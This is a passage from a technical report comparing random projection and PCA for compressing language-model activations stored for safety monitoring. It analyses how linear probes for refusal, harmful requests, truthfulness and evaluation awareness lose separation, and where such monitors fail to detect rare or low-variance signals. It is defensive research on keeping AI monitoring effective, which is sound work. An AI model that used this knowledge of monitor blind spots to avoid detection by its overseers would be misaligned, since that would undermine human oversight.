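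Kabán calls the ratio Tr(Σ)/λ_max the effective rank. It is 4,096 for equal noise and about 100 in the third case. When it is far above m, the first term in the denominator dominates and the separation is roughly √m |δ|/√Tr(Σ). An operator could estimate this from a sample of full activations before deciding on m. *Dimension-Adaptive Bounds on Compressive FLD Classification*, an earlier paper by Kabán and Durrant, likewise replaces d with an intrinsic dimension when the data do not fill the whole space.

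Only experiments can show whether a safety-relevant concept in a language model lies along a high-variance or a low-variance direction. The variance along that direction also determines how well PCA works on the same activations.

### Retraining with few labels

The figures so far assume unlimited training data. With limited examples, having fewer dimensions is partly an advantage. The 2017 bounds by Kabán and Durrant contain one term for the error from learning on limited data, which grows with √(m/N) for m dimensions and N examples, and others for scores whose sign the projection flips. Going from 4,096 dimensions to 256 cuts the learning term to a quarter. They point out that if few signs flip, the compressed classifier may generalise better than one trained on the original data.

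But a probe in 256 dimensions can still need many training examples. In Kabán's bound, with 1,000 examples and m = 256, estimating the covariance by itself lowers the guaranteed separation by about 40%. On full activations, the same 1,000 examples would give a covariance matrix with no inverse, so the developer would need to regularise it. *A bound on the performance of LDA in randomly projected data* (2010) similarly proves a limit on the extra error that tightens as training data accumulate, without assuming that the data are sparse. An operator with only a few dozen labelled examples and a probe that already works on full activations would probably do better with the substitute, which needs no labels.

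### Margin guarantees

Another set of theorems makes no assumption about noise. They assume that the probe w classifies every example correctly, and they start from the margin γ, the smallest value of |w·x|/(|w||x|) over all the examples. This ratio is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the probe and the activation x. If the probe has length 1, an activation of length 100 with a score of 5 has a margin of 0.05.

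*Random Projection, Margins, Kernels, and Feature-Selection* (Blum, 2006) gives the main theorem. Suppose a probe separates two classes with margin γ, and the data is randomly projected to a constant times (1/γ²) log(1/(εη)) dimensions. Then, with probability at least 1 − η, some probe on the projected data has a margin of γ/2 on all but a fraction ε of cases. The number of dimensions needed doesn't depend on the original dimension. The proof uses the Johnson-Lindenstrauss argument on the examples and the probe's weight vector w together. If the projection changes no example's angle with w by more than about γ/2, every example stays on the correct side of the decision boundary. Allowing a fraction ε to fail replaces the logarithm of the number of examples with log(1/ε) in the number of dimensions needed.

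Arriaga and Vempala (2006), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Learning*, use this approach to explain that wide-margin concepts are easy to learn because the number of examples needed does not depend on the number of attributes. Balcan, Blum and Vempala (2006), in *Kernels as Features*, show that 1/γ² features, up to logarithmic factors, also suffice when a kernel defines the similarity between examples. They compute these features by running the kernel on unlabelled data, so their method is closer to a fitted projection than to a random one.

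For the activation with a margin of 0.05, 1/γ² is 400, and projected weights would need about 2,160 dimensions to reduce the exact probability of a sign flip to 1%. After centring, the deviation has length 30, so the margin rises to 1/6, 1/γ² falls to 36, and about 190 dimensions are enough.

This agrees with the separation formula. If the deviation of 30 is almost entirely noise that is equal in every direction, the noise per direction is 30/64 = 0.47, and a score of 5 is 10.7 standard deviations from zero. Projection to 256 dimensions divides that by 4, to 2.7. The margin calculation gives the same number, since γ√m = 16/6. A concept this well separated before projection remains detectable at m = 256, but one with D = 4 is mostly lost.

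The margin must be measured relative to the activation's length. *Is margin preserved after random projection?* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2012) shows this with four points in the plane. Say the points at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) are harmful and those at (−1, −1) and (1, −1) are harmless. The vertical coordinate separates the two classes with a gap of 1 on each side of zero. After projection onto a random line, they remain separable if the line is within 45 degrees of vertical, which has a probability of one half. If the horizontal positions change to −10 and 10, the vertical gap stays the same, but the probability of separation drops to 6%. At −100 and 100, it is 0.6%. The normalised margin also drops, from 0.71 to 0.10 and then 0.01, so it correctly reflects the higher risk. Large variation unrelated to the concept causes the failure here, as with the 100 loud directions.

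Shi and colleagues also object that the earlier theorem never guarantees perfect separation, because the number of dimensions goes to infinity as ε goes to zero. Their alternative covers every example in a finite training set. If N examples are separable with margin γ, then with probability at least 1 − η the projected examples are separable with margin at least γ − 2ε/(1 − ε), provided

m > 12 ln(6N/η) / (3ε² − 2ε³)

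With 1,000 examples, a 5% chance of failure and a centred margin of 1/6, the condition requires m to be more than 8,000, about twice the length of the original activation. At m = 256 the guaranteed margin is negative whatever γ is, so the theorem doesn't show whether the classes overlap. The sign-flip probability, which is exact for a Gaussian R, is much more informative for an operator choosing m.

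Shi and colleagues prove their result by showing that the projected weights Rw still separate the examples. A retrained probe can therefore do at least as well as Rw on its training data, but this doesn't determine how well it does on new activations.

### A single random direction

At m = 1, the projection is a dot product with one random vector. Blum shows that if a probe separates the classes with margin γ, a random direction has an error rate of at most 1/2 − γ/4 with probability at least proportional to γ. For γ = 0.05, this bound is 48.75%, only slightly better than guessing. Trying many directions and combining the better ones can produce an accurate classifier, but finding them requires labels.

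Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (August 2026) measured this limiting case in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Their paper, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, is a study of whether models represent the difference between being tested and being used normally. For each layer, they built a probe by averaging the differences in activations across 16 pairs of prompts, where the two prompts in a pair differed only in whether they mentioned a real user or an evaluator. They then tested the probes on 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark and 100 real user conversations. In every model, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. When they replaced the probes with random unit vectors as a control, the AUROC stayed close to 0.5 at every layer of all six models.

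The average of 0.5 is uninformative by itself, since a random direction is as likely to rank the classes backwards as forwards. But the results stayed close to 0.5 over ten repeats, so individual random directions didn't separate the classes well either way.

The control shows that the probe had found something specific. It does not show that random projections in general destroy the signal, because a signal too weak to detect along one random direction may be usable across many. The typical separation along one random direction is |δ|/√Tr(Σ). If that ratio were 0.1, a single direction would have an AUROC of about 0.53, too close to chance to detect with 100 prompts of each type. But if the noise were spread over far more than 256 directions, a probe retrained on 256 random projections would have a separation of about √256 × 0.1 = 1.6 and an AUROC of 0.87.

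Projecting onto a few random directions is not much better than projecting onto one. Cannings and Samworth (2015), in *Random-projection ensemble classification*, project 200 simulated observations from 50 dimensions to two and find that typical projections destroy the class structure. When they draw 100 projections and keep the one with the lowest estimated test error, the classes separate clearly. By default, Cannings recommends projecting to five dimensions, picking the best of 50 projections, and repeating this 500 times. But choosing projections by their error on labelled data fits them to that data, and the operator of an archive has to choose R before knowing which concept to look for.

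### Concepts spread over several directions

The harmful and harmless means may differ a little along many directions rather than a lot along one. A Gaussian or orthogonal R treats all directions alike, so only the combined difference δ matters. For example, sixteen perpendicular directions with a separation of 1 each give D² = 16 in total. With equal noise, the AUROC after projection to 256 dimensions is 0.76, the same as for a single direction with D = 4.

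Harmful activations may come in several types, each shifted along its own direction. Suppose there are four equally common types, each 4 standard deviations from the harmless mean. A single linear probe has to point along the average of the four shifts, where each type is only 4/√4 = 2 standard deviations from the harmless mean, giving an AUROC of 0.92. Using four probes, one for each type, and taking the highest score gives 0.99. After projection to 256 dimensions with equal noise, the single probe falls to 0.64 and the four probes to 0.65. Knowing the separate types now gives almost no benefit, because the highest of four noisy scores is often high by chance.

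A random projection preserves the geometry of the concept much better than its separation from the noise, because it can approximately preserve all distances within a low-dimensional subspace. If the concept occupies K directions and R is Gaussian, R multiplies lengths within that subspace by factors roughly between 1 − √(K/m) and 1 + √(K/m). At m = 256, lengths change by up to about 20% for a concept that occupies ten directions, while the factors range from about 0.4 to 1.6 for one that occupies 100. If the concept occupies more than 256 directions, R maps some combinations of them to zero.

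Telling many concepts apart takes few more dimensions than telling two apart. In the bound by Shi and colleagues, the number of classes appears only inside the logarithm, so with 1,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, distinguishing 100 classes requires about 40% more dimensions than the two-class formula gives. The dimension-adaptive paper reports the same logarithmic growth for Fisher's discriminant. An archive large enough for one probe of a given strength is therefore nearly large enough for a hundred, as long as each concept stands out from the noise as clearly as the first.

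## PCA and other projections fitted to data

Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard fitted projection, keeps the directions along which activations vary most. If a safety signal lies along one of those directions, PCA preserves it better than a random projection does. If the signal lies elsewhere, PCA can remove it completely, even where a random projection would keep part of it. Measurements on language models have found examples of both cases.

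### How PCA chooses its directions

To fit PCA, an operator collects a sample of activations, preferably many more than 4,096, and subtracts their average μ from each one. The covariance matrix of the centred sample contains the covariance of each pair of coordinates. Its eigenvectors are 4,096 perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the sample's variance along it. The operator sorts the directions by variance, largest first, and keeps the first 256 as the rows of a matrix P. The compressed version of an activation x is P(x − μ).

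Multiplying the compressed activation by Pᵀ and adding μ gives an approximate reconstruction of x. Its average squared error equals the sum of the 3,840 discarded variances, and no other set of 256 directions gives a smaller error. Tembine (2026) stresses in *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis* that the objective of minimizing this error doesn't include labels or the harm from a missed detection.

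The loss of a safety signal follows a different formula. Suppose the operator fits PCA to harmless activations, and harmful ones vary in the same way around their own mean. Write λₖ for the variance along the k-th direction and δₖ for the difference between the class means along it. The earlier formula for the best separation then becomes

D² = δ₁²/λ₁ + δ₂²/λ₂ + … + δ_d²/λ_d

PCA keeps the first m terms of this sum. Dropping a low-variance direction adds little to the reconstruction error, but low variance also makes any difference between the class means along that direction easier to detect.

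In the earlier example, the means differ by 3 along a direction with a noise standard deviation of 3, and by 2 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the operator uses PCA to keep only one direction, it will be the first, which holds 97% of the variance. The separation then falls from 4.1 to 1, and the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.76. Keeping the second direction instead would have preserved nearly all of the separation. Even if harmful examples make up half of the sample, PCA's first direction tilts only slightly towards the mean difference, and the separation rises only to 1.1.

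For a concept that lies along a single principal direction with noise variance λ, PCA gives D² = |δ|²/λ if it keeps the direction and 0 if it drops it. A random projection with a retrained probe gives, to a close approximation,

D_R² = |δ|² / (λ + κ)

where κ is the number that makes the sum of λₖ/(λₖ + κ) over all directions equal to m. This extends the formula in the previous section to any pattern of noise. With equal noise of variance 1 and m = 256, κ is again 15.

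The table shows the results of both formulas for a concept with D = 4 on full activations (an AUROC of 0.998), assuming enough data to find the true principal directions and the best probe weights.

| Standard deviation of the noise | AUROC, PCA to 256 | AUROC, random projection to 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 in 256 directions, including the concept's, and 1 elsewhere | 0.998 | 0.89 |
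| 1 in half of the directions and 0.5 in the other half, including the concept's | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 100 in 100 other directions and 1 elsewhere | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In the second and third rows, PCA keeps everything or nothing depending on a twofold difference in noise. The two methods tie in the first and last rows because PCA selects effectively at random among equally noisy directions.

### Bases built from labelled examples

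An operator with labels can choose directions that separate the classes. For two classes with the same noise, the single direction given by Fisher's discriminant keeps all the separation that a linear probe could use. For K such classes, K − 1 directions are enough. A simpler option is to use the weights of existing probes as the rows of the projection matrix, which amounts to storing the probes' scores.

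Such a basis does badly on concepts that nobody labelled. With equal noise, a concept unrelated to the ten probes typically keeps only √(10/4,096), or 5%, of its separation. A concept with D = 4 would fall to D = 0.2, an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.76 for a random projection to 256 numbers. A matrix with the ten probe directions and 246 random rows reproduces the known probes exactly, and its AUROC for a new concept is less than 0.01 below that of the fully random projection.

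A stored probe may cover only part of its concept. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise rhetorical questions, using one dataset from Twitter and one from Reddit. The two probe directions had a cosine of only about 0.2 to 0.4. Each probe still worked on the other dataset, with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8, but the two often ranked different examples as the most rhetorical. On the Reddit data, the Reddit probe ranked long arguments highest, while the Twitter probe ranked short interjections highest.

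Probes also depend on the method used to find them. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) derived a refusal direction in Qwen3-1.7B in three ways, and the resulting directions were 50° to 81° apart. An operator who builds a basis from probes would therefore be wise to include several for each important concept, trained on different data.

### Evidence that probes survive PCA

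Yao and colleagues ran most of their analysis on 64 principal components. They tested the effect of this reduction on mean-difference probes, whose weights are δ, and found that it changed the AUROC by less than one percentage point across models and layers. Logistic-regression probes trained on the same components reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Twitter data, better than the mean-difference probes, so the components hold a good deal of usable signal. Rhetorical questions are not themselves a safety concern, but the models were fairly large (Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B) and the data came from real conversations.

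A mean-difference probe has less separation to lose from PCA than other probes do, because it gives the most weight to the directions where the class means are furthest apart, however noisy those directions are. In the two-direction example above, PCA lowers its separation from 1.4 to 1 and the best probe's from 4.1 to 1. A test with mean-difference probes would therefore show a moderate loss even though the best probe had lost three-quarters of its separation.

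Kazei found this geometry in Qwen3-1.7B. At layer 28, the difference between the average refusal and the average wrong answer lies almost entirely within the top two principal components. The trained probe's direction is 63° away and does not lie in that plane.

Yao and colleagues argue that later components can add little, because the 64th already explains well below 1% of the variance, but they did not compare logistic-regression probes with and without PCA. They assume that variance measures usefulness, which is the point in dispute. Thousands of small components can also add up to a large share of the variance.

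Kazei's main experiments give more direct evidence about trained probes. The probes read the model's activation just before it answered a factual question and predicted, among other things, whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer. Each probe was a logistic regression on a few principal components of a 2,048-dimensional activation. Varying the number of components from 4 to 64 changed peak accuracy by no more than five percentage points for any predicted outcome. Two components were enough to tell refusals from wrong answers with 87% accuracy, compared with 73% for always guessing "wrong".

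Refusals are probably an easy case for PCA, because such a common and stereotyped behaviour is likely to produce a lot of variance. They made up 147 of the 549 examples in that comparison, and nearly all of them opened with the same phrase about the model's knowledge cutoff. Kazei picked the best layer separately for each setting and found that 4 components do nearly as well as 64. The sweep stopped at 64 components, so it can't show what either loses relative to all 2,048 dimensions.

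PCA missed most of one direction that affects the model's behaviour. Kazei used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features, to find one feature that triggers the opening words of a refusal. Adding enough of this feature to the activations made the model start a refusal on all 30 questions that it had previously answered wrongly. No direction within the 16-component basis has a cosine above 0.37 with the feature, though 16 random directions would typically reach only 0.09.

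Detection didn't get worse in this case. Combining the feature with the probe left the AUROC at about 0.944, so the missing part carried no extra information about which answers were refusals. But an investigator who later searched a PCA archive for that feature would find very little of it.

### Signals outside the leading components

The signal for whether a model's answer is correct seems to be much more diffuse. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded the gap between the probability the model assigned to each option and the ideal value, 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. They tried to predict this gap using between 1 and 100 principal components of the 4,096-dimensional activations. The predictions kept improving up to 100 components at every depth in the model.

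In the first five layers, three components held over 90% of the variance, yet adding more components kept improving the predictions. An operator following the usual rule of keeping 90% of the variance would have stopped at three and missed that improvement.

The signal was weak even in the best layers, where 100 components explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in the gap, a correlation of about 0.26. But a weak signal can still be useful. When Miao and colleagues used a small neural network on full activations to correct the models' answers, DeepSeek-7B-Chat's accuracy on a reading-comprehension test rose from 56% to 73%. They did not measure how much of that improvement would remain with only 100 components.

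*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), gives variances for a model with the same width as the running example. They trained probes on layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell true statements from false ones. The share of variance along the probe's direction depended heavily on the task:

| Type of statement | Share of variance along the truth direction |
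|---|---|
| Two facts about cities joined by "and" | 29% |
| One fact about a city | 17% |
| One negated fact | 14% |
| Counting over 2 cities | 3.3% |
| Counting over 5 or 6 cities | 1.1% |
| Arithmetic with one operation | 1.0% |
| Arithmetic with two or three operations | 0.5–0.7% |

A 1% share of the variance is large for a single direction, since the average across 4,096 directions is only 0.024%. At most 204 perpendicular directions can each hold 0.49% or more, the lowest share in the study. If the truth direction were a principal direction, PCA with 256 components would therefore keep it, while PCA with 64 might not. But probe directions need not line up with principal ones, and a direction that overlaps slightly with a very high-variance one can reach 0.49% while lying mostly in the part that PCA discards. Poulis and colleagues did not test probes on truncated activations, so their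 figures indicate a risk of loss but don't measure it.

The low shares of variance also partly reflect weak signals. True and false statements overlapped heavily in the harder counting and arithmetic tasks, so the difference between the classes produced less variance. One-operation arithmetic is more worrying for PCA, because the probe separated the classes well there with only 1% of the variance.

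These studies used datasets in which the concept was common and much else was held constant. When every sentence has the form "The city of Paris is in France", truth is one of the few things that can vary. An operator building an archive would fit PCA to ordinary traffic, which varies in many more ways and may rarely contain the concept. The concept's share of the variance would probably be smaller there, so good results for PCA on a balanced dataset may overstate how well it would work in an archive.

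*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) tests whether the model itself depends on low-variance directions. The paper projects the activations in the middle blocks of GPT-2 onto their leading principal components, lets the model continue, and measures its perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. Keeping 64 of the 768 dimensions preserved about 99% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 524. Keeping 256 dimensions preserved about 99.9% of the variance, but perplexity was still 145.

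The model clearly uses information in the remaining 0.1%. But this test is harsher than monitoring, because the later blocks had never seen truncated activations and could not adapt to them, whereas an operator can retrain a probe. GPT-2's variance is also so concentrated, with two directions holding 90% of it after block 3, that a high percentage of retained variance means very little. Kazei reduced this kind of problem by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before PCA, which seems a sensible default.

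Salfati compared the 128 highest-variance directions at block 15 of Mistral 7B with the 128 that best predicted the final block's output. The two sets overlapped by only 4%. If overlap means the average squared cosine, two unrelated sets of this size would overlap by about 3%, so a direction's variance was almost useless for judging how well it predicted the output.

Another of Salfati's arguments is less convincing. He defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to changes along it, and he finds that sensitivity is roughly equal across GPT-2's 768 dimensions. He concludes that importance is spread broadly and that no direction is safe to discard. But if sensitivity is roughly equal and variance is concentrated, their product must be concentrated too. The perplexity results are better evidence for his conclusion.

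### A case constructed to defeat PCA

Tembine proves that PCA can retain more than 99.9999% of the variance while erasing all information about a rare event with serious consequences. The proof assumes that the principal coordinates are statistically independent and that the label depends only on coordinates that PCA discards. The compressed data are then independent of the label, so the best possible classifier always gives the same answer. If the event is rare enough, that classifier can still be nearly 100% accurate.

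The result follows almost immediately from the assumptions, so it shows that total failure is possible but not how often it occurs. Independence is a strong assumption for a language model. Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, but they can still depend on one another, in which case the retained components might carry some information about the event.

Suppose activations have the running example's dimensions, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1,000 in 100 directions, 0.11 in another 156, and 0.1 in the remaining 3,840. A concept with D = 4 lies in the last group. PCA to 256 dimensions keeps 99.99996% of the variance but none of the concept, so the AUROC is 0.5. After a random projection to 256 dimensions, a retrained probe would still reach an AUROC of 0.71. If 300 directions instead of 100 had a standard deviation of 1,000, both methods would perform at chance.

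Tembine proposes two changes to PCA. The first, tail-preserving PCA, gives labelled examples of the rare event extra weight when computing the covariance. At best, the reweighting makes the two classes count equally, which multiplies the variance along the concept's direction by 1 + D²/4, where D is the separation between the classes. For D = 4, this is a factor of 5. That is enough for PCA to keep the concept's direction in the example with 100 loud directions, where its variance only has to exceed that of the 156 slightly noisier ones. It would not be enough with 300 loud directions, although Fisher's discriminant would still work.

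The second, expectile PCA, needs no labels. It gives extra weight to the activations that the current basis reconstructs worst, then refits the basis and repeats. Tembine reports good results on credit-card fraud data, but the supporting theorem assumes that the rare events cause the largest reconstruction errors. That seems unlikely for a concept like the one in the running example. With noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction, the squared error from 3,840 discarded directions averages 3,840 and typically varies by about 88 from one activation to the next. A harmful activation with D = 4 adds at most 16 on average, which is too little to stand out from that variation.

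### PCA and random projection at equal size

*Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, by Wang and Zhang (2026), compares PCA directly with random projections, but on image networks. They used three networks trained on ImageNet photos: ResNet-18 and VGG-16, which produce 512 numbers per image, and EfficientNet-B0, which produces 1,280. They trained linear probes to sort images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes, using 5,000 training images with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels replaced by wrong ones. The 10,000 test images kept their correct labels. They then trained the same kind of probe on varying numbers of principal components, and on random orthogonal projections to the same numbers of dimensions.

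The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The values for random projections are the default probe's accuracy plus the reported gain. The tuned probes come from a separate experiment, which used 4,000 images with noisy labels for training and 1,000 with correct labels to choose the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

| Network | Wrong labels | All dimensions, default | Random projection | Best PCA | All dimensions, tuned |
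|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 73.6 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 64.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 78.6 |
| VGG-16 | 20% | 70.6 | 73.0 | 76.6 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 40% | 60.4 | 67.1 | 73.2 | 75.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 20% | 68.3 | 80.2 | 86.1 | 87.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 49.0 | 76.0 | 85.0 | 85.9 |

Both projections improved on the default probe in all six settings, and random projections gave roughly 40% to 75% of PCA's gain. PCA usually did best with 40 to 100 components. With correct labels, neither method helped, and the probes did best with all or nearly all dimensions.

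Projection helps here because it limits overfitting. A probe with hundreds of weights per class can partly memorise the wrong labels, and reducing the number of weights makes this harder. For ResNet-18 with 40% wrong labels, the gap between training and test accuracy fell from 21.7 percentage points with all dimensions to 4.1 with 40 PCA components. Random projections limit overfitting in the same way but lose some of the signal. PCA lost very little because the first 40 components held at least 98.5% of the separation between the class averages.

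Regularisation also reduces overfitting, and it does so without discarding any dimensions. The tuned probe on all dimensions beat both projections in every row of the table. When Wang and Zhang also tuned the regularisation of the PCA probes, the full-dimensional probes still scored 0.6 to 2.7 points higher. They therefore recommend PCA for diagnosing overfitting, not as a remedy for noisy labels. An operator who has the full activations should tune a probe on them and use projection only to save space.

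It is uncertain how far PCA's advantage carries over to safety monitoring. The networks had learned to classify photographs, so differences between kinds of object probably dominated their activations. A safety concept may be much less prominent in a model trained to predict text. The advantage also shrank on a harder image task with 100 classes, where PCA gave no gain when 20% of the labels were wrong and a gain of only 1.7 points when 40% were wrong. The wrong labels were random, whereas an AI model that labels training data for a safety probe may make the same mistake repeatedly. The study also measured overall accuracy, which is a poor guide to performance at a 1% false-alarm rate.

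None of the language-model studies described above shows whether PCA or random projection is better for a safety archive, because Yao, Kazei, Miao and their colleagues did not test their probes on random projections of the same size. A useful experiment would fit PCA to ordinary traffic, project the same activations with a random matrix, and tune probes on both for safety concepts that played no part in choosing the basis. Until someone runs it, the choice rests mainly on calculation and on results from other settings.

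### When the traffic or the model changes

An operator fits a PCA basis to one sample from one model, but both the traffic and the model will change. Results from Yao and colleagues suggest that the basis can depend strongly on the traffic. They used two datasets that both contain questions from social media. In the same model and layer, the leading components from one dataset had an average cosine near zero with the corresponding components from the other. This measure exaggerates the difference, because two bases can span the same space with their components in a different order. The Reddit dataset had only 384 training examples, which makes its later components unreliable.

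Changes in traffic can also harm probes that use full activations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on the 450 prompts in XSTest and applied them to prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. The AUROC fell from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84, depending on the model. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. A PCA basis fitted to the old traffic could add to this loss by discarding whatever distinguishes the new harmful prompts.

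The same study found that replacing the model did much less damage. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

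If rotation were the only change and the noise were equal in all directions, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of its separation after a rotation by θ. That predicts 82% to 86% for the reasoning models. The probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was into directions that don't affect their scores.

Tsatsos tested probes, not PCA bases, but the same reasoning gives a rough estimate for a basis. Suppose the safety direction lay within the old basis and then rotated 35° directly out of it. If noise is equal in all directions, a retrained probe would keep 82% of the separation, and a concept with D = 4 would still have an AUROC of 0.99. The loss would be smaller if part of the rotation stayed within the 256 retained dimensions, and could be larger if the direction rotated into a low-noise part of the space that the basis omits.

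Tsatsos also measured 38 other directions in the reasoning models, mostly based on arbitrary groupings of the prompts, and they rotated about as much as the safety direction. The new model's high-variance directions have therefore probably shifted too, which makes the old basis less efficient. How much the activations change depends heavily on the kind of training. Some models trained only by reinforcement learning had activations almost identical to those of their base models, with cosines of at least 0.9998, so an old basis should work well for them.

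An operator can check whether the basis has become outdated by measuring the share of each new activation's squared length that falls outside it. This has to be done when the activation is captured, because that part is then discarded. A rising share means the basis no longer fits the traffic. A stable share is weaker evidence that the basis is still adequate, because a new safety signal with little variance would barely change it.

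Refitting the basis gives newly archived activations different coordinates from older ones. The operator can still use old probes on new activations if they keep every P and μ. As with a random projection, a probe with weights v on the compressed activations corresponds to one with weights Pᵀv on the full ones. Yao and colleagues show that the offset also has to change, from b to b − (Pᵀv)·μ. The operator can apply this converted probe to new activations before compressing them. Old activations cannot be fully converted to the new basis, because it may include directions that the old one discarded.

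A random projection never needs refitting, so the same matrix R can be used for any traffic and any later model of the same width. But probes on its output still need new thresholds when the traffic changes, and new high-variance directions in the activations can obscure a weak signal.

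## Rare features and very low false-alarm rates

A random projection affects a feature the same way whether it is active on half of all tokens or on one in a billion, whereas what PCA keeps depends on how often each feature occurs in the sample. Random projection is not necessarily the safer choice for rare dangers, however, because a monitor for them also needs a very low false-alarm rate, and at such rates the projection can remove nearly all of a probe's ability to detect them.

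A feature's frequency p is the share of tokens on which it is active, and its strength a is how far it moves the activation along its direction when active. Rare features needn't be weak. A request for help with a nerve agent may appear on one token in 100,000 and still shift the activation a long way, while a slightly formal tone may be present in half of all text and shift it very little. Detection also depends on how many other features are active on the same token, since each can add to the score. Both PCA and random projection have trouble with weak features. PCA also has trouble with rare features, and random projection with tokens on which many features are active.

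### What rarity does to PCA

Suppose a feature is either off or on at strength a. Its contribution to the activation has mean pa and mean square pa², so it adds a variance along its direction of

pa² − (pa)² = p(1 − p)a²

With a = 5, the feature adds a variance of 6.25 in a test set where half of the examples have it. On traffic where one token in 100,000 has it, the added variance is 0.00025, which is 25,000 times smaller, even though the feature is just as strong when it occurs.

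Suppose the noise has a variance of 2 in 256 directions and 1 in the other 3,840, and the feature lies along one of the quieter directions. In the balanced test set, that direction has a total variance of 7.25, more than any other, so PCA to 256 dimensions keeps it and a probe has an AUROC above 0.999. On real traffic, its total variance is 1.00025, so PCA drops it and the AUROC falls to 0.5. The feature would have to be active on about one token in 24 for the variance to reach 2, the threshold for PCA to keep the direction. After a random projection to 256 numbers, a retrained probe has an AUROC of about 0.8 in both cases.

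The operator also has to estimate the variances from a sample. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains how misleading these estimates can be when the number of samples n is not much larger than d. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the sample variances along the principal components still spread from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². With 100,000 activations of 4,096 numbers, that is from 0.64 to 1.45. A direction with some extra variance ℓ stands out from this spread only if

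ℓ > √(d/n)

In the textbook's simulations with 500 dimensions and 1,000 samples, the threshold is 0.71. An extra variance of 1.5 produced a clear outlier, while 0.5 had no visible effect.

*Sparse PCA* (Feldman, Misiakiewicz and Romanov, 2024) reports that below the threshold, the top component is nearly perpendicular to the feature when d and n are large. Above the threshold, the squared cosine of the angle between them approaches (1 − γ/ℓ²)/(1 + γ/ℓ), where γ = d/n. For the balanced test set, ℓ = 6.25, and the formula gives a cosine of 0.74 with 1,000 examples and 0.96 with 10,000.

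The next table applies the threshold to a feature with a = 5, noise of variance 1 in every direction and d = 4,096.

| Frequency of the feature | Extra variance | Activations needed | Of these, with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 6.25 | 105 | 52 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.25 | 67,000 | 670 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.025 | 6.6 million | 6,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00025 | 66 billion | 655,000 |

A probe trained on labelled data may need only tens or hundreds of examples. For PCA, the data would have to contain the rarest feature in the table 655,000 times before the top component began to tilt towards it.

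These figures are only a rough guide to language models. *Mathematics of Data Science* cautions that the simple threshold can fail when the noise differs between directions or isn't normal. Feldman and colleagues note that for normally distributed data, no method can find a direction below the threshold if that direction is equally likely to point anywhere. But a rare feature is far from normally distributed. It contributes nothing on almost every token and jumps suddenly on the few others, so a method that looks for such jumps could in principle find it with far less data. Sparse autoencoders, discussed below, are one attempt to do this.

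### Interference from other active features

A language model can represent far more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. Suppose one feature has direction (1, 0) and another has direction (0.6, 0.8). On a token where only the second is active, at strength 1, a probe for the first feature with weights (1, 0) still gives a score of 0.6, which is called interference. A better probe has weights (1, −0.75), which give a score of 1 when only the first feature is active at strength 1 and 0 when only the second is. But a probe can cancel at most one other feature this way for each dimension beyond the first.

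Suppose 100 other features are active on a token, each with strength 1 and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. The dot product of two such directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096 = 1/64. The 100 contributions are as likely to be negative as positive, so their sum has a standard deviation of √100/64 ≈ 0.16, about a sixth of the signal from a feature of strength 1.

After an orthogonal projection to 256 numbers, the dot products have a standard deviation of 1/16 and the interference rises to 10/16 = 0.63. The feature's own contribution stays close to 1, so its separation from the interference falls from 6.4 to 1.6, the same factor of four as for equal noise. Retraining the probe doesn't help if the 100 active features come from a pool of many thousands, because the interference then comes from all directions about equally.

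The table shows how this affects detection. Its last two columns give the share of feature-containing tokens that a probe catches at two false-alarm rates.

| Dimensions | AUROC | Caught at 1 false alarm in 100 | Caught at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.99999 | 99.998% | 99.6% |
| 2,048 | 0.999 | 98.6% | 79% |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 81% | 30% |
| 512 | 0.95 | 47% | 7% |
| 256 | 0.87 | 23% | 2% |

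Despite an AUROC of 0.87, the probe misses 98% of true cases when the false-alarm rate is held to 1 in 10,000. That rate requires a threshold 3.7 standard deviations above the average harmless score, and the feature raises the score by only 1.6 standard deviations. Even halving the dimensions, which barely changes the AUROC, loses a fifth of the detections.

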